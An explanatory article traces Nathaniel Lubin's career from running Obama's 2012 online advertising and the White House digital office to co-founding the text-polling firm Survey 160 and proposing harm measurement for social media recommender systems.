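# Nathaniel Lubin: from Obama's digital campaigns to platform accountability

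## What did Lubin do for Obama's campaigns and in the White House?

Nathaniel Lubin is an American digital strategist who ran the paid online advertising for Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign. He then led the White House Office of Digital Strategy, which handled the president's online communication with the public. He later co-founded a polling company, and since 2021 he has researched the harm that social media platforms may do to their users. He came to that subject after years of working to get people to click, sign up or donate, and counting how many did.

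The dates below come from Nathaniel Lubin's website, his official White House biography, and press reports of his departure in 2015.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2008 campaign | Volunteer in New Hampshire, then email marketing for Obama |
| After the 2008 election | Part of the group that launched Bully Pulpit Interactive, a digital advertising firm |
| 2011–2012 | Director of digital marketing, Obama for America |
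| Early 2013 | Digital director, Presidential Inaugural Committee |
| 2013 to 1 May 2015 | Head of the White House Office of Digital Strategy |
| 2015 onward | Consultant, through his own firm, Lubin Strategies |
| 2018 onward | Co-founder of Survey 160, which polls people by text message |
| 2020 onward | Founder of the Better Internet Initiative, a nonprofit that helps online creators make educational videos |
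| 2021 onward | Fellowships at Cornell Tech and, from 2022, at Harvard |

### The 2008 campaign and its methods

Lubin started as a volunteer in New Hampshire, according to the Benton Institute's *White House digital strategy director to step down*. Nextgov's *White House digital strategist steps down* reports that he moved to email marketing while still a student at Harvard. The 2008 campaign had 13 million email addresses and raised $500 million online, according to Mother Jones' *Meet Obama's Digital Gurus* (2012).

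The 2008 campaign already used the advertising methods that Lubin later used on a bigger budget, though he did not run its advertising. Culture Digitally's *The 2008 Obama Campaign and Online Advertising* (2012), which draws on interviews with the staff, describes these methods in detail. The campaign wanted its online ads to expand its base of supporters, get more of those supporters to register and vote, and win over some undecided voters. It needed a metric for each goal, a number that a team tracks to judge success. To measure growth in the base, staff counted new email addresses and donations. To measure persuasion, they counted how many people clicked through to features such as a "tax cut calculator", which showed users what they would save under Obama's plan.

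Clicks are a form of engagement, which means anything users do online that can be counted, including comments, shares and time spent. Advertisers see clicks immediately, so staff could change a picture or headline, see whether the number rose, and change it again. This process, called optimization, works only as well as the metric fits the goal. Donations were themselves a goal of the campaign, but a click on a tax calculator was at best a hint that somebody might be changing their mind. Staff measured voter registration more carefully, comparing the names of people who had clicked an ad and signed up online with the lists of new voters that state officials publish, to see who had actually registered.

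Andrew Bleeker, who directed Obama's internet advertising in the 2008 general election, founded Bully Pulpit Interactive afterwards. Lubin helped launch the firm and handled accounts including the Democratic National Committee and the USO, a charity for military families. ClickZ's *Digital Ad Spend Gap Widens Between Obama and Romney*, an analysis of campaign filings up to May 2012, found that most of the online ads for Obama and the national party went through Bully Pulpit. The firm worked closely with the re-election campaign's in-house team, which Lubin led by then.

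### Running the advertising in 2012

Lubin joined Obama for America, the re-election campaign, before it launched in 2011 and stayed to the end. By his account, his team grew to 25 people. It was part of the department run by Teddy Goff, the campaign's digital director, who oversaw more than 200 staff, according to CDO Club's *Teddy Goff*. Some later articles give Goff's title to Lubin, including AdExchanger's *Political Ad Dollars Are Calling, But For Some It's A Siren Song*. In a 2015 interview for that article, Lubin called data and optimization "a pillar of the Obama campaign".

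Lubin's official biography puts his budget at more than $112 million and calls the programs it funded the largest of their kind in politics up to then. Lubin estimates that this was about 22% of the campaign's media spending and close to 10% of all its spending. Outside estimates are lower. Brookings' *Communications Lessons from the 2012 Presidential Election* puts Obama's spending on digital outreach through Facebook, Google and Bing at about 10% of his advertising budget. Lubin's figures imply a media total of roughly $510 million. A tenth of that is $51 million, close to a press estimate of $52 million for the campaign's online ads in 2012. The lower figures may cover fewer kinds of spending. The program was still big for its time. ClickZ counted $26.9 million in spending by the end of May, three and a half times what Mitt Romney's campaign had spent. If the full $112 million is right,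 the campaign spent about three quarters of it in roughly the last five months.

The fullest description of the campaign's persuasion work comes from Google, which sold the campaign ads. Google's *Obama for America persuades voters on YouTube* quotes Lubin on sending different videos to Latino audiences, young people and women, many of whom television no longer reached. He also bought ad space in the contested states early, before demand raised prices, while keeping some freedom to change the plan as new polls came in. On Election Day, the campaign took over the banner at the top of YouTube's home page, and more than 400,000 people used the ad to look up their polling place.

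Google compares that number with Obama's combined margin of victory in five states, which was smaller. The comparison exaggerates the ad's effect, because the people who looked up a polling place lived all over the country and many of them would have voted anyway. To know how many votes the ad added, the campaign would have had to withhold it from a randomly chosen group of voters and compare turnout.

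*A Research Agenda for Online Political Advertising*, a scholarly history of the field up to 2012, cites a survey in which 86% of people opposed having political ads tailored to them, and 64% said that such targeting would make them less inclined to support the candidate behind it.

### How return on investment set the budget

Most advertising budgets are fixed in advance. Lubin writes that he earned the right to set his team's budgets for several advertising drives by return on investment, so that results determined how much the team could spend, and that this was unprecedented. Earlier campaigns had already used returns to judge ads and divide money among them. The scholarly history records that John Kerry's 2004 campaign told its online advertisers it did not care what the ads said so long as they made a return. In 2008 Obama's staff tracked each person who clicked an ad for thirty or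 sixty days, added up what that person gave or did, and moved money towards the ads that did best.

A fundraising ad that brings in more than it costs pays for the next one, so a fixed ceiling on spending only loses the campaign money. But returns shrink as spending grows, because the first ads reach the keenest supporters and later ones reach people who care less. A campaign that wants only money should therefore keep buying ads until an extra dollar of advertising raises just one more dollar. It can't identify that point from the average return over the whole program. Lubin names scaling up the spending while keeping it effective as a central challenge of the job.

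In 2008, according to Culture Digitally, the campaign would accept raising only fifty cents for each dollar it spent on an ad if the ad reached people it could not reach otherwise, or if it wanted email addresses more than immediate donations. The addresses were useful later because the campaign could write to their owners repeatedly.

Lubin's own fundraising result for 2012 is "nearly $150 million at a 500+% return on investment". The phrase has two readings, depending on whether the return is net or gross of cost:

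- Net: (raised − cost) ÷ cost = 5. Each dollar spent brought back six, so $150 million cost about $25 million.
- Gross: raised ÷ cost = 5. Each dollar brought back five, so $150 million cost about $30 million.

Both sums are slightly too high, because Lubin qualified his figures with "nearly" and "+". Either way, more than $80 million of the $112 million went to work not meant to pay for itself, mainly persuading voters, registering supporters and getting them to the polls. The same $25–30 million also bought growth in the email list, which Lubin puts at more than 7 million addresses. Even if the list accounted for all of that spending and the donations for none, each address would have cost about $4.

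He also reports that over 350,000 voters registered through online ads in battleground states and that optimization saved an estimated $30 million. The first figure is plausible given CDO Club's count of more than a million online registrations for Goff's whole department. The second is harder to judge because it depends on what the campaign would have spent without the testing, which Lubin's website does not give. The 500% return has a similar weakness if the team followed people after they clicked, as its predecessors did in 2008, and credited the ad with every dollar they went on to give, including dollars they would have given without seeing it.

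### What independent reporting shows about the testing

A randomized experiment, which marketers call an A/B test, avoids that difficulty. The campaign shows different versions of a message to randomly chosen groups. The groups are otherwise alike, apart from chance differences, so a difference in donations comes from the version they saw.

The best outside evidence that Obama's campaign worked this way concerns its fundraising emails, which Lubin did not run. Toby Fallsgraff directed the email team and Amelia Showalter directed digital analytics. MarketingSherpa (2013) describes their routine. The team divided the list into segments, such as donors and non-donors, and drew a random group from each. It tested different messages on those groups, picked a winner, and then tested three subject lines for that message. It sent the best combination to everyone else in the segment. The team did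 this nearly every day for months.

In one test of subject lines, the best would bring in $2.5 million and the worst less than $500,000, according to Econsultancy's *Seven lessons Obama's digital team learned from A/B testing emails*. Bloomberg Businessweek (2012), which saw some of the campaign's data, reported tests of as many as 18 versions at once. The staff bet on which version would win and were bad at predicting it. Plain links beat attractive buttons, and ugly yellow highlighting worked. Even the winners stopped working as well after a while, so the team had to test again. Most of the $690 million that Obama raised online came from the campaign's emails. Lubin's $150 million probably overlaps with that sum, because people who joined the email list through an ad then received those emails.

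Showalter's team also found that sending more email did no measurable damage, since hardly anybody unsubscribed. But unsubscribe counts don't measure irritation, and Fallsgraff told Bloomberg Businessweek that the volume of email was "at least mildly irritating to some people", including his own father.

### The Office of Digital Strategy

After the election, Lubin became digital director of the Presidential Inaugural Committee, which organized the January 2013 ceremonies and a National Day of Service. Later that year he moved to the White House. Macon Phillips, the previous director of digital strategy, left for the State Department in 2013. Lubin says he began leading the office that year, although CIO's *White House uses social media to amplify Obama's big speech* called him acting director in January 2015.

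Kori Schulman, the office's director of online engagement, told PBS in *How the White House made this year's SOTU a social media affair* that having a White House team devoted to reaching the public online was "totally new territory". About two dozen people worked there, in five rooms of the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, according to *Obama's Social Media Team Tries to Widen Audience for State of the Union Address* (2015), a New York Times report. They produced videos, graphics and posts, and increasingly broke news. On 8 January 2015, reporters flying with Obama pressed his spokesman, Josh Earnest, about the next day's announcement, but he told them nothing. Forty-five minutes after the plane landed, the White House put a video on Facebook in which Obama offered free community college. It became the most-watched video his White House had made.

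Much of what the press credited to Lubin was the work of the whole office or began before he arrived. The clearest case is the "enhanced" State of the Union, a webcast of the president's annual speech with charts and figures beside the picture. The White House announced the feature in January 2011, in *You've Never Seen a State of the Union Address Like This Before* (2011), before Lubin joined its staff, but Nextgov names him as the feature's developer. He led the office that produced the 2014 and 2015 editions. The Benton Institute describes his role more carefully, saying he helped orchestrate the 2015 rollout, including the decision to announce policies online before the press had them.

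The White House's *SOTU by the Numbers* (2014) reported 132 graphics and more than 1.4 million views of the stream, up 38% on 2013. The White House's *The Enhanced 2015 State of the Union* (2015) reported more than 1.2 million views, a fall of about 14%. It noted that peak traffic had risen by roughly half since 2014 and viewing time by 45%, but did not compare total views. Some of the audience may have gone elsewhere. Clips on Facebook drew almost 1.5 million views during the speech, and the transcript on the publishing site Medium drew more than 400,000. Whether the webcast had grown or shrunk depended on the metric, and there was no donation total to settle the question, as there had been in the campaign. The New York Times report found the political effect unclear. Obama's approval rating had edged up but was no higher than 50%.

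The website We the People let anyone petition the administration, on subjects from gun control to the deportation of the singer Justin Bieber. Nextgov's *State Taps Atlantic Media CTO to Manage Digital Diplomacy Program* (2014) credits its creation to a team under Tom Cochran, who had since left the White House. Lubin's website lists work on the petition site during his years at the White House, including an interface that let outside programmers use its data.

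Lubin says two projects meant the most to him. One was the rescue of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance marketplace that barely functioned when it opened in October 2013. He describes himself as part of the recovery effort, alongside leaders at the White House and the health department. The program reached its original goal of 7 million sign-ups in the first year. Another aide, Marlon Marshall, was responsible for the White House's enrollment drive, according to News Sniffer's *Marlon Marshall, key White House aide, steps down Friday*.

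The other was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Lubin claims "a leadership role" in the policy process that led Obama to publicly support it in 2014. The New York Times report confirms that the White House relied on social media to announce its position, which supports the office's role in the publicity. The only evidence that Lubin helped shape the policy is his own account.

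### The quarrel with the press

Reporters had complained about this way of working before Lubin took over. *Obama image machine whirs as press access narrows* (Benac, 2013) described a White House that acted as its own news agency while shutting journalists out. In his first term, Obama took questions at 107 short sessions with reporters, compared with 354 for George W. Bush. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directed a public policy center at the University of Pennsylvania, objected to the enhanced webcast in particular. She argued that people who got their news from it heard no criticism and no one asking whether claims were accurate.

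In November 2013, when Lubin was at the White House, 38 news organizations protested that officials barred their photographers from events and then posted official pictures of those events online. The Los Angeles Times' *Nearly 40 news outlets accuse Obama administration of limiting access* (2013) quotes them calling these pictures "visual press releases". The complaint was about access and the president's photographers more than the digital office, but sites such as Flickr and Twitter allowed the official pictures to substitute for press photographs. Columbia Journalism Review's *The President and the Press*, a study of every official exchange between Obama and the press corps in 2014, concluded that the relationship was more distant than at any time in half a century.

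Jay Carney, then press secretary, denied that official photographs could replace independent journalism and promised to work on the photographers' concerns. Dan Pfeiffer, Obama's senior adviser, told the New York Times that the administration wanted the evening news as well as Facebook, "an and-both strategy". Some figures support him. Benac's article also reports that Obama gave 674 interviews in his first term, three times as many as Bush, and held twice as many solo press conferences. In remarks that WNYC Studios broadcast, Earnest went further, saying that the president's responsibility was to the American public and that the press corps would have to put up with some frustration. The presenter, Bob Garfield, replied that what a president owes the public is to answer for his actions. Garfield had the stronger argument, because interviews let a president choose the time and the questioner,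 and a Facebook video lets him avoid questions altogether.

Lubin left on 1 May 2015, aged 28. Earnest thanked him for pushing colleagues to challenge their assumptions and take risks. Lubin's successor, Jason Goldman, was already in place. Reuters reported in *Obama names former Twitter exec White House's first Chief Digital Officer* (2015) that Obama had given the new title to Goldman, a former head of product and board member at Twitter, on 24 March. Goldman also took over the Office of Digital Strategy.

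## Why did Lubin co-found a text-message survey firm, and how does it work?

Lubin's advertising team in 2012 could count donations and sign-ups, but those numbers measure little of what people think. To learn whether an ad changed anyone's mind, a campaign has to survey people, and that was getting harder. American pollsters had long relied on dialing random phone numbers. Jackson and Stapleton report in *Live-Text Surveys in Probability Panels* that response rates for that method have fallen to single digits, which makes each interview more expensive.

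Online panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, are fast and cheap, but volunteers may differ from everyone else, and some are frauds. Panels also run short of people in small groups, so a pollster may not find 400 voters from one legislative district, or 400 customers of one company, in any panel. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Survey160* describes Lubin's firm as trying to reach people in small areas, on customer lists and in particular segments of the electorate.

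### From a media project to a company

Survey 160 grew out of a project on measuring news audiences. In 2017 Lubin led a group at Harmony Labs, a nonprofit that studies the influence of media, and his website describes several products the group sketched. One was a research panel that struggling publishers would build together, sharing its value in proportion to their contributions, but the publishers were too fragmented to agree on it. Another was software for conducting surveys by text message, which became Survey 160 in 2018. The name presumably refers to the 160-character limit of a standard text message.

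Lubin's co-founder, Kevin Collins, had been head of research at the Analyst Institute, which tests how progressive groups contact voters. Lubin had his own use for better surveys at the time, because from 2017 to 2019 he worked on the Peoria Project, which sorted Americans into nine groups by their values and tested messages on each.

The firm's early money and customers came largely from the political left. Its investors include Higher Ground Labs and New Media Ventures, which both back progressive startups. According to Higher Ground Labs' *Company Profile*, the firm's goal for 2020 was to make text surveys a standard tool "to help fuel a growing progressive wave". In one early poll, Survey 160 and the research firm Gradient Metrics interviewed people who had donated to presidential campaigns in 2016, a group that would be hard to recruit from an ordinary panel. By 2020 the firm was working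 for Joe Biden's campaign, but it was also doing Covid research for the Kaiser Family Foundation. Lubin reports that revenue more than doubled in both 2019 and 2020 and that the company later became steadily profitable.

### A live text interview, step by step

In a live text interview, an interviewer sends questions and receives answers by text message. The pollster starts with a list of cell phone numbers, which may come from voter registration records, a client's customer list or a random draw.

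An interviewer must then send each person an opening message by hand, because the federal Telephone Consumer Protection Act bars texting cell phones with an automatic dialing system unless the recipient has agreed beforehand. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that a texting platform is not such a system if a person must actively dial each number. AAPOR's *Texting for Research* (2025), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, describes these rules and summarizes several of the firm's experiments.

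The opening message names the sender, asks for a few minutes and explains how to refuse. To study how much it should reveal about the survey's length, Collins and Lubin pooled 46 experiments in 2021, covering 2.6 million attempts to reach people. Being specific about the length helped for surveys of up to about 10 to 12 questions and hurt for longer ones. Telling people later that they had nearly finished also kept them from quitting, but only if the interviewer had not given the length at the start.

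Some surveys then check that they have reached the right person. When interviewers asked people to confirm their names and dropped those who didn't, the remaining people's answers on gender and birth year matched the voter records better. But a fair number of people refused, and asking for only an initial and a surname didn't help.

The questions then go out one at a time. The respondent types a number or a few words, the interviewer records the answer, and the software uses it to choose the next question, so someone who does not plan to vote can skip the question about which candidate they prefer. The software tracks quotas so that once a survey has enough women over 65, for example, interviewers can concentrate on groups that are still short. If someone replies "STOP", their number goes on a do-not-text list. The software can also give random groups different wordings, which turns the survey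 into a randomized experiment.

People can reply to texts when it suits them, so one interviewer can keep several conversations going at once. Higher Ground Labs, an investor in the firm, says this produces four to five times as many completed interviews per hour as phoning. That figure measures only speed and doesn't show whether the survey reaches the right people.

### When a web link works better

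A text-to-web survey uses the text message only to deliver a link to an online questionnaire. Extra questions cost very little because no interviewer has to handle the answers, and each question can run longer than the 160 characters of a text message. But people must trust a link from a stranger. *Improving Trust in Surveys by Focusing on the Respondent User Experience* (Collins, 2024) lists this trust among the things researchers ask of respondents, along with their time and private information.

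Collins and two colleagues compared live text interviews with texted survey links in experiments presented in 2022. Live interviews had higher response rates and lower costs when the survey was short, while links did better beyond 30 questions. In later work, which Jackson and Stapleton cite, Collins found that links start to do better at 15 to 25 questions. Most respondents in the 2022 experiments said they preferred answering by text, but people who dislike texting strangers were unlikely to have responded. Neither method consistently produced the more representative sample.

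Lubin also studied how long a survey should keep trying to reach people. Before Kentucky's 2023 elections, he, Collins and Alex Dawahare randomly assigned voters to different sequences of texts and phone calls. A second round of texts raised the average cost per interview, but it also brought in more people who seldom take part and made the estimates more accurate.

### Gallup's objections and the newer evidence

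In 2017, the year of the Harmony Labs project, the polling company Gallup advised against surveying the general public by text alone. *Using Text Messaging to Reach Survey Respondents* reports an experiment on people who had agreed to receive Gallup's texts. Gallup randomly assigned them to a phone interview, a text interview or a texted survey link. About 40% responded by phone, compared with 11–13% in the two text groups. Of those who started a 12-question text interview, 19% gave up partway, compared with none by phone. Gallup also objected that the 160-character limit forced awkward wording, that the law required consent, and that texting did not fix the makeup of the sample, since text respondents were slightly younger than the others but also better educated.

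The phone rate overstates how well phone surveys usually do, because Gallup drew its participants from its own daily survey and its panel, and these people had already shown they would take part in its research. Even a quarter of that rate would be a good result for a pollster calling strangers.

The objection about consent has held up better, though the main obstacle is now the phone companies rather than the law. The FCC's 2020 ruling left room for texts sent by hand. But the wireless industry's 2023 guidelines call for consent before any organization's first text, with no exception for researchers or manual sending, and carriers increasingly enforce them by blocking messages. AAPOR concludes that surveys that make first contact by text can't succeed under those guidelines, and it has told the FCC that overly strict consent rules make representative samples harder to get. Carriers make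 their decisions in private and can change them quickly, which puts a business that relies on texting strangers at risk.

Panels avoid the problem because members can give consent when they join. SSRS, a survey research company, has a panel of about 50,000 adults, most of whom it recruited by writing to randomly chosen addresses. Jackson and Stapleton, who work there, compared two polls of its members from March 2025. The Washington Post's poll had 11 questions, sent by text over 16 hours. CNN's had 98 questions online and stayed open for 89 hours, with reminders. Among members who had agreed to texts, 26% completed the text poll and 43% the online one. After six hours, though, 23% had completed the text poll and 13% the online one. Respondents to the two polls were similar overall, but those who answered by text included more Democrats and fewer college graduates, so their education levels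 were closer to the population's.

This was not a randomized experiment, and the difference in length alone could explain much of the gap in response. Software also sent the questions, since members had consented to that. The comparison supports texting as a quick way to reach people who have already agreed to it, who are easier to reach than people who haven't.

### Recruiting by text: the SSRS example

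Texting strangers is harder. In 2025 SSRS began texting people on prepaid cell phone plans, which need no contract or credit check, to invite them onto its panel. McPhee, Collins and Kline (2026) presented the results for SSRS and Survey 160 in *Using Texting to Pre-Paid Cells to Reach Underrepresented Populations*. The first message, from "Lily", offered $10 for a quick poll about current events and gave the choice of yes, no or Spanish. Anyone who said yes received a link to the questionnaire, making this a text-to-web survey. Partway through recruitment, SSRS asked people to join the panel.

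Applied to 100,000 prepaid numbers, the rates they report work out as follows:

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Number passes screening and receives a text | about 98% | 98,000 |
| Person agrees to take part | 2.3% | 2,250 |
| Person completes the survey | 30% | 680 |
| Person joins the panel | 74% | 500 |

These rates are close to those of the best of three rounds. At the weakest round's rates, only about 280 people would have joined. Even the best round had a response rate of 0.7%, far below what pollsters get by phone, so cold texting has to be justified by its cost and by whom it reaches. The $10 payments come to about $14 for each new panel member, before the cost of sending the texts. The second big loss comes after people say yes, when seven in ten don't complete the online survey. Some of them probably didn't want to click the link.

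Texting did reach people whom the mail had missed:

| Group | US adults | Joined by mail | Joined by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–24 | 11.6% | 5.3% | 13.9% |
| Hispanic | 18.4% | 12.9% | 17.7% |
| High school education or less | 37.5% | 24.0% | 41.7% |
| College degree | 36.3% | 47.4% | 24.1% |

People who joined by text were also poorer, more often renters, and less likely to have voted in 2024. The text recruits include too few graduates and the mail recruits too many, so the two methods work better together than alone. Gallup found the opposite in 2017, probably because it texted people it had already recruited by other means.

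Keeping the new members was harder. Their odds of completing their first panel survey were 40% lower than those of mail recruits, and still 35% lower after McPhee and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other traits. Across later surveys, their response rate was about nine percentage points lower, but the gap shrank to three points once the researchers accounted for people who had skipped the first survey. The researchers suspect that the switch away from texting after recruitment put people off, and suggest sending the first invitation by text. Text recruits failed checks for careless answers no more often than mail recruits did.

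### Replacing respondents with language models

Instead of interviewing people, some researchers now ask a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to answer as a person of a given age, sex and party might. On the podcast Cross Tabs, Collins discussed the dangers of these "synthetic" samples and ways AI could support human experts, such as sorting answers people give in their own words. His company sells interviews with real people and would lose business if synthetic samples worked.

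Verasight, another survey firm with the same interest, tested simulated respondents in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* It gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of 1,500 real respondents and had it predict their answers to questions about Donald Trump and voting for Congress, and to a new question on housing. Verasight judged models "severely lacking" on new questions, but GPT-4o-mini was a small model, and today's are far more capable. Miller (2025), in the Stanford article *Social Science Moves In Silico*, is more hopeful about simulated subjects but accepts that they have limits.

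The usual tests can't settle the dispute because they compare only totals. A model may correctly predict that 45% of people approve of a president and still be wrong about which people do. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Hsu and colleagues (2026) propose giving a model one person's answers to some questions and checking its predictions of that person's answers to others. This is a fairer test for pollsters who care about small groups, where errors about individuals are less likely to cancel out.

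### What 146 experiments found about political ads

Lubin went back to making political media while Survey 160 was growing. At the end of 2019 he started a nonprofit, Fellow Americans, and a production partner, Incite Studio, to bring new creators into advocacy and measure what their work achieved. By his account, they had a core team of 13 within a year and made more than 500 videos, and their partners spent over $35 million distributing material. The work included making and testing content for a Biden campaign program worth more than $10 million. His nonprofit the Better Internet Initiative gives online creators fellowships and helps them test videos on subjects such as public health and climate change. Its 2023 group had more than 80 fellows.

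Lubin does this work because, according to his website, even leading experts are bad at guessing which messages will succeed. He helped test that belief in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, a 2024 article by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues in the *American Political Science Review*. The article analyzed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had commissioned from Swayable, an ad-testing company, for the 2018 and 2020 elections. It covered every experiment that met its criteria, so campaigns could not hide disappointing results. Lubin and three Swayable employees supplied the data and declared a financial interest in the company. Four outside researchers did the analysis and were free to publish whatever they found.

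In each experiment, people were randomly assigned to watch either a campaign's video or a public service announcement on an unrelated subject, such as texting while driving. They then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The average ad shifted that rating by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races, 1.2 points in congressional and other lower-level races in 2020, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race.

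These effects are small, but some ads did much better than others. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical ad falls from the average, was about half the average effect, so an ad could easily be 50% more persuasive than average. Almost nothing about an ad's content predicted this. The researchers checked tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other features, and compared the results across elections. In 39 comparisons, only pushiness had a consistent and statistically significant effect. "Pushy" ads improved opinions of candidates in both sets of 2020 races, though they did not reliably change how people planned to vote.

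If nobody can predict the best ad, testing is worth paying for. The researchers assumed that television advertising normally costs $200 for each extra vote, so $1 million buys 5,000 votes. If a campaign spends $100,000 of that on tests and finds an ad 50% better than average, the remaining $900,000 buys 6,750 votes. In their simulations, campaigns did best by spending roughly 10–13% of their media budgets on testing.

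The weak point is using survey responses to predict votes. People answered right after watching an ad, and its effect may fade long before they vote. The simulations allow for smaller effects in real life but assume that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion, so an ad that is 50% more effective in a survey is also 50% more effective on television. The researchers know of no direct test of this assumption.

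Swayable tested ads in 20% of the closest House races in 2018 and 56% in 2022. Its *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* says it tested ads for "the overwhelming majority" of campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. Rich campaigns gain the most from testing because they can afford more tests and show the winning ad to more people. In the simulations, they paid about $50 less per vote than small campaigns, and Hewitt and colleagues warn that testing therefore increases the influence of money in elections.

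## How did Lubin's fellowships lead to a proposal to limit platform optimization?

Campaigns tested whether their video ads won people over. Social media companies run similar experiments on their own products, mostly to see whether a change raises engagement. During two fellowships that began in 2021 and 2022, Lubin worked out a proposal to make those experiments measure harm as well.

### The two fellowships

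In 2021 Lubin became a visiting fellow at the Digital Life Initiative, a research program on technology and society at Cornell Tech in New York. He studied how to regulate platforms by their effects on people instead of by rules about content, and whether digital tools could help reverse the decline in social trust.

The Harvard fellowship was part of the Institute for Rebooting Social Media, a three-year project of the university's Berkman Klein Center. According to the center's *Announcing the 2022-23 RSM Assembly Fellows* (2022), the first 13 fellows would work on new interfaces, protocols and other projects from October 2022 to April 2023. The technology investor Reid Hoffman was one of the funders. In the paper from his fellowship, Lubin cited Hoffman's book *Blitzscaling* as an example of the industry's focus on growth.

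Sources differ on when the fellowships ended. Media Rights Agenda's *Applications for the Rebooting Social Media Assembly Fellowship Opens* listed March 2023 as the program's end date. A biography from the conference organizer Concordia (2023) still described both fellowships as current that September, and Lubin gives no end date for either. The Berkman Klein Center called him an Assembly Fellow as late as August 2023 but now lists him as an affiliate.

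### Facebook's most active users

In February 2022, while at Cornell Tech, Lubin and two co-authors published a study in The Atlantic of people who behave badly on Facebook. *Facebook Has a Superuser-Supremacy Problem* (Hindman, Lubin and Davis, 2022) analyzed public activity on the 500 US pages with the most engagement, using 2020 data covering 52 million users. Its main finding was that the top 1% of accounts produced 35% of all interactions, such as likes, shares and comments, and the top 3% produced 52%, according to extracts a reader posted on the web annotation site Hypothesis (2022).

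In *How toxic superusers determine what everyone else sees on Facebook*, Quay describes how the researchers checked what these "superusers" posted. They drew a random sample of 30,000 users and took the most active 1%, or 300 accounts. Of those, 219 had made at least 25 public comments in two months. The researchers judged that 68% of the 219 spread misinformation, posted spam, made bigoted comments or wished violence on their enemies, and most of these accounts did several of these. With a sample this small, the figure could be off by about six percentage points. The 68% includes both people who called for shootings and people who pasted the same comment on page after page.

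In a WNYC radio interview, *Facebook's 'Superusers'*, Lubin added that about 18 months later Facebook had removed only around 5% of the worst abusers. The presenter, Brian Lehrer, said that 1% of users were responsible for about 45% of all the content reaching everyone else. That overstates the study, which counted interactions on popular public pages and had not yet been peer reviewed.

The researchers' boldest claim was that superusers decide what others see, because Facebook's ranking formula gave points for engagement. Facebook replied that they had misunderstood the formula, which predicts what each person wants to see. Lubin acknowledged on air that outsiders did not know exactly how it worked. A personalized feed could still favor a post because a few hyperactive people had commented on it, but counting those comments can't show how much they changed anyone's feed.

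Hindman and his co-authors also proposed having each of Facebook's 15,000 moderators review several dozen of the most active users and permanently remove repeat offenders. They argued that this would sharply reduce abuse within days. At 35 users each, the moderators would cover 525,000 people, about 1% of those in the data. The researchers expected engagement to fall too, and accused Facebook of tolerating abusers for that reason. A later experiment supports the prediction about engagement, though it can't show Facebook's motives. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) randomly hid toxic posts from people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those people spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads.

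### Why moderation was not enough

Removing abusers deals with what they post, but a loud minority can also change how people see everyone else. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues found that people greatly overestimated the proportion of Facebook users who had shared false news, putting it at 47% on average. Such overestimates can make people more cynical about society, even if no single post breaks a rule.

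Lubin was already considering this wider problem when he told WNYC that Facebook should direct its moderators to the most active abusers, but also that ranking by engagement needed "counterweights". In August 2022 he developed the idea in an essay for MIT Technology Review with Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who studies the ethics and governance of AI. CHAI's *Social Media is Polluting Society. Content Moderation Alone Won’t Fix the Problem* (2022), a summary from Gilbert's research center, reports their argument that even perfect moderation would miss many of the problems people blame on moderation. They proposed treating social media companies as potential polluters and directly measuring their effects on the population.

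The full version, a white paper titled *Accountability Infrastructure* (Lubin and Gilbert, 2023), followed in June 2023. It starts with the recommender system, the software that selects and ranks what each user sees. On a video platform, the system fills each person's queue with a small part of what users and advertisers upload. It records the person's response to each video and reorders the queue to get more of whatever the company wants, usually time spent on the platform. Moderators remove some videos before they enter the queue, but they don't control what the system learns to promote.

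This leads to a distinction between acute and structural harm. Acute harm comes from a discrete act over a short time, such as a threat, and moderators can deal with it post by post. Structural harm builds up in a population through exposure to a system. Suppose a feed leads teenagers to compare themselves with others and feel worse, which makes them scroll more. The system then counts the extra scrolling as a success and shows them more of the same, though every post may be harmless by itself.

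### The public-health precedent

Lubin and Gilbert model their approach to structural harm on the 19th-century fight against epidemics. In 1854 John Snow traced cholera in London to a contaminated water pump without knowing what organism caused it. Many reformers of the time wrongly believed that foul air spread disease, but they still pushed for cleaner streets and hospitals, and London's stinking river led the city to build sewers that carried waste away from its water supply. Germ theory later explained why that worked. Lubin and Gilbert compare posts to the water, websites to the pumps, and runaway feedback to the risk of infection.

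They conclude that society can start measuring harm and acting on it before scientists agree on the exact cause. The history of cholera supports them only in part. Everyone agreed that fewer deaths were better, and officials were already counting deaths. *Accountability Infrastructure for Recommender Systems*, a conference poster by Lubin and Gilbert (2022), notes this advantage and describes platforms as larger and more opaque. Snow also had a clear idea of where to look because cholera cases clustered around one pump, whereas almost every teenager uses several platforms.

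### How companies would measure harm

Companies already have most of the tools they would need, since they release new features to a small share of users, compare those users with everyone else, and often survey them. Lubin and Gilbert want them to add a measure of population health to these comparisons. A company could still optimize for engagement, but only among changes that don't push the health measure below an agreed limit. Without evidence of harm, it could optimize as it liked. Lubin's advertising team worked under a similar limit in 2012, but on the cost of each donation.

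A suitable measure has to fit into a product team's normal work and be simple enough to compare across products. It also has to concern a public interest strong enough to justify limiting a company. The authors would begin with mental health and social trust, which they expect people of all parties to care about. Their candidates include:

| Measure | What the user does | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
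| Patient Health Questionnaire | Answers two or eight questions | Depression |
| Mental Health Continuum | Answers 14 questions | Emotional, psychological and social well-being |
| SCOFF | Answers five questions | Risk of an eating disorder |
| General trust question | Says whether most people can be trusted | Trust in others |
| Photographic Affect Meter | Picks one of 25 pictures | Current mood |
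| Phone or fitness tracker | Agrees to share sleep or heart-rate data | Physical signs linked to well-being |

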